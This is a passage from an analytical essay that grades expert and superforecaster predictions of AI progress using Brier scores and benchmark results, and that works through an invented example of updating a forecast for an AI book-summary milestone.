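|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.12 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.17 |

A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell an easy milestone from a hard one. B rules out five milestones and gives five others a 60% chance. Three of those five arrive, so B is also calibrated. C favours the same five as B but is too confident about them.

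### Scoring the 2016 survey

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) used this method on the AI researchers' forecasts for 32 tasks. Levermore took the median years they gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, he judged which tasks AI could do. The survey defined a task as feasible if a lab could get AI to do it with up to a year's work, so he counted anything a lab had publicly done by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier. He then compared these results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

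Levermore estimated that the experts expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that 10 were. Their Brier score was 0.21. An older copy of his article gives 0.19, because he later changed his verdicts on two tasks. Only one change affected the score, his new verdict that AI could explain its moves in a computer game, which the experts had thought unlikely so soon.

When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened from 0.213 to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled them only once. Across all possible shuffles of his probabilities, the average score is 0.27, and about one in nine shuffles scores at least as well as the experts did. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (9 ÷ 32) would have scored 0.216, almost the same as the experts. The experts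 were about right on how many tasks AI would master, but their score is weak evidence that they knew which ones.

Levermore also rounded the probabilities down. The experts gave the history essay a 10% chance within two years and 50% within seven, so a straight line gives 38% at five and a half years, but he counted it as 10%. He thought this rounding penalised the experts unfairly, and it does make them look too pessimistic, because the rounded probabilities add up to only 6.8 tasks. However, using straight lines for all 32 tasks leaves the score almost unchanged, at 0.216. The higher probabilities improve the score on tasks that AI mastered but worsen it on others, such as beating people at the video game Angry Birds, where the forecast rises from 50% to 80%.

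Levermore's use of public results could matter more. A lab may be able to do something it has never tried or has kept secret, so ten is probably an undercount, as he acknowledges. His 90% range was 7 to 15 tasks. If five of the tasks he had rounded to 10% were also feasible, the Brier score would rise to 0.34.

### Was the history essay on time?

Levermore concluded that AI progress in text generation and coding had been faster than the experts predicted, and progress in games and robotics slower. Most of the text tasks that AI achieved early involved answering questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded the same 32 tasks a few months later and listed the dates from the 2022 survey. The table shows six tasks that involve producing text.

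| Task | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Levermore's verdict, February 2023 | Alexander's verdict, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2023 | 2025 | Not done | Done in 2023 |
| Answers to open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | Done | Done in 2022 |
| Answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | Done | Done in 2022 |
| Translation | 2023 | 2027 | Not done | Not done |
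| US Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | Not done | Not done |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not done | Not done |

They disagree only about the essay, and both could be right, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, between the two assessments. But the essay also shows how much a forecast's score depends on the scoring method. Alexander compares the median date with the date of arrival, and by that method the 2016 forecast was exactly right. If Levermore had counted the essay as done, the same forecast would have been one of the experts' worst, because it gave a 10% chance to something that happened, and their Brier score would have risen to 0.24.

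In a 2023 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argued that experts had been too conservative about language models. She accepted that the 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but noted that milestones in language and programming had come sooner than expected and those in games and robotics later. Her stronger evidence came from the 2022 survey, whose respondents expected the essay milestone to take years. She judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached it within months.

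Alexander agrees about the 2022 survey. By his count, AI had reached nine of the survey's milestones by mid-2023, all earlier than the median forecast, and the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. That makes him doubt the 2016 success too. If researchers always say a moderately hard task is five to ten years away, their forecasts will look accurate whenever they are asked five to ten years before AI can do it. Neither he nor Levermore could test the forecasts for writing a novel, because the experts' deadline was decades away.

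### Future dates for tasks already done

Some of the 2022 forecasts gave future dates for milestones AI had already reached. The poker program Pluribus beat champions in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the survey's poker milestone, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach it in 2027. In the October 2023 survey, after GPT-4's release, the forecast date for the essay milestone was also still in the future.

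One reason is that Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it, so that the surveys would be comparable. A respondent who sees a task on a list of future milestones may assume that it is unsolved or harder than it sounds. But this can't be the whole explanation. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the 2022 survey, met five milestones that no system had met before. Respondents would have been right to assume that these five were unsolved, but the median predicted waits were still between four and ten years.

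Alexander suspects that many respondents made up their answers on the spot and used the number of years to express how hard a task sounds, regardless of the survey year. Across the 32 tasks, the median forecast moved three years later between those surveys, half the shift expected if respondents had given the same number of years both times.

Other respondents may have read the task strictly. The essay has to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, so a researcher who had seen ChatGPT write competent but dull essays could reasonably conclude that the task hadn't yet been achieved. The judges who marked it as achieved were applying their own idea of a high grade.

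The form of the question probably also contributed. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods, the shortest being ten years, couldn't answer "already". If a respondent is almost sure that AI can already write the essay and gives 95% for ten years, the simplest curve through that answer doesn't reach 50% until 2.3 years after the survey. A box marked "already feasible" would fix this. Without one, anyone using a survey forecast that is only a few years away should first check whether current systems can do the task.

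### Forecasters' record since 2021

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check, and most of the early ones were far too low. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores for June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57% on the MMLU exam. The results were 50% and 68%. Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year were much better, but Sarma and colleagues report that the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

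A 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters showed the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the results that occurred.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21% | 9% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 44% | 20% |

Both groups were least surprised by QuALITY, the closest of the three to summarising. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably but gave no clear advantage over the program.

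The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel made a similar error late in 2025. Its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the article that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. With so few problems, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the result is good evidence that 14% was too low, but not that AI was exactly five years ahead of the forecast.

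In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours of work 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior and expecting very fast progress. Those who followed AI closely did better. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, so about 80% of the intervals should contain it. The table shows five of the questions.

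| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

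The intervals were close to well calibrated on FrontierMath but much too narrow or too low on revenue. These percentages are less reliable than they look because everyone forecast the same events, so one surprise makes many forecasts wrong at once. Only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals.

Some forecasts have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI soon automates its own development, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score at that point was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

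In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) examines his own forecasting errors. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He explains that he often placed his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and the faster trend continued. He also gave too little weight to small early gains, since a rise from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

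### How far coding results carry over to writing

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer and developers can reward a model for a correct one. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026. No program can check whether a novel is worth finishing, so there is less reason to expect such a large jump in fiction. Liu and colleagues' raters still preferred human summaries to those of the leading models in the spring of the year AI nearly completed FrontierMath.

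Forecasting errors also differ by field. The 2016 experts predicted dates that were too late for text and too early for robots, so correcting all their dates by the same factor would have made one set of forecasts worse. A record of underestimating progress in coding is therefore a reason to give a higher probability to writing milestones arriving early, but not to halve the expected wait for a novel.

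For predicting when AI will write a bestseller, the revenue and public opinion questions may be a better comparison than the benchmarks, because sales would depend partly on how readers treat a novel with a model's name on the cover. The AI Digest forecasters predicted several benchmarks well, but they underestimated what people would pay for AI and overestimated how many would worry about it.

### Revising a forecast after a new result

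Forecasters can also overreact to news. Alexander describes how Metaculus' date for one version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, then fell again. According to Epoch AI, FrontierMath forecasts in the AI Digest survey were about 30% too low if made before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and about 10% too high if made afterwards.

The remedy is to decide in advance what each possible result would mean. Take the summary milestone drafted earlier, which requires a system to pass on at least 18 of 20 unseen novels. In an invented example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives it a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 40% for 2029 to 2032, and 35% for later or never. Before a trial on 20 novels planned for mid-2027, she writes down the pass rate she would expect from the best system in each case: 70% if the milestone is close,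 60% if it is a few years off and 50% if it is distant.

By mid-2027 no system has reached the milestone. She had assigned 5 of her initial 25 percentage points to those six months, so she removes them and scales up the rest to total 100%. The best system then passes on 14 of the trial's 20 novels. If its true pass rate is *p*, the chance of exactly 14 passes is 38,760 × *p*^14 × (1 − *p*)^6. She multiplies each of her probabilities by the chance for the matching value of *p* and scales the results to total 100% again.

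| Arrival | Forecast at the end of 2026 | Mid-2027, before the trial | Chance of 14 passes | After the trial, at face value | After allowing for a bad trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 25% | 21% | 19% | 38% | 33% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 40% | 42% | 12% | 49% | 47% |
| Later or never | 35% | 37% | 4% | 13% | 20% |

The last column allows for the trial being a poor guide, for example because the graders were lenient or the model had seen the novels. She gives this a 30% chance, and assumes that a poor trial would produce 14 passes 10% of the time whatever the true date. The chance of 14 passes in the first row then becomes 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 16%, and she adjusts the other rows in the same way. Her median date moves from mid-2031 to mid-2030.

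The same method has to push dates back after poor results. With only 10 passes, it would have cut her estimated chance of arrival by the end of 2028 to about 9%. A forecaster who brings dates forward after good results but ignores disappointing ones will drift towards early dates whatever happens.

A coding record calls for a smaller revision. Suppose she thinks such a record is 1.5 times as likely if the summary milestone is close as if it is distant, and 1.25 times as likely if it is a few years off. Her estimate of the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 would rise from 21% to 26%. She should count the news once, even if the same model then sets records on five similar tests.

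Large revisions are sometimes justified when new evidence bears directly on the question. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace the best human researchers to 2027, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Until then, even the most optimistic of them had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so a forecaster using the procedure above would include both ends of that range.

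The forecaster should keep her old forecasts and score them alongside the new ones. If a system reaches the summary milestone in 2030, her revised probabilities for the end of 2028 and the end of 2032 will have a better average Brier score than the originals, 0.07 compared with 0.09. If no system reaches it until after 2032, the revised probabilities will score worse, 0.38 compared with 0.24. One milestone can't show whether she revises well, and this one would take years to resolve. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months. For long texts, these could include next year's rate of unsupported claims in book summaries, or how often readers prefer a new model's chapters to a published novelist's.
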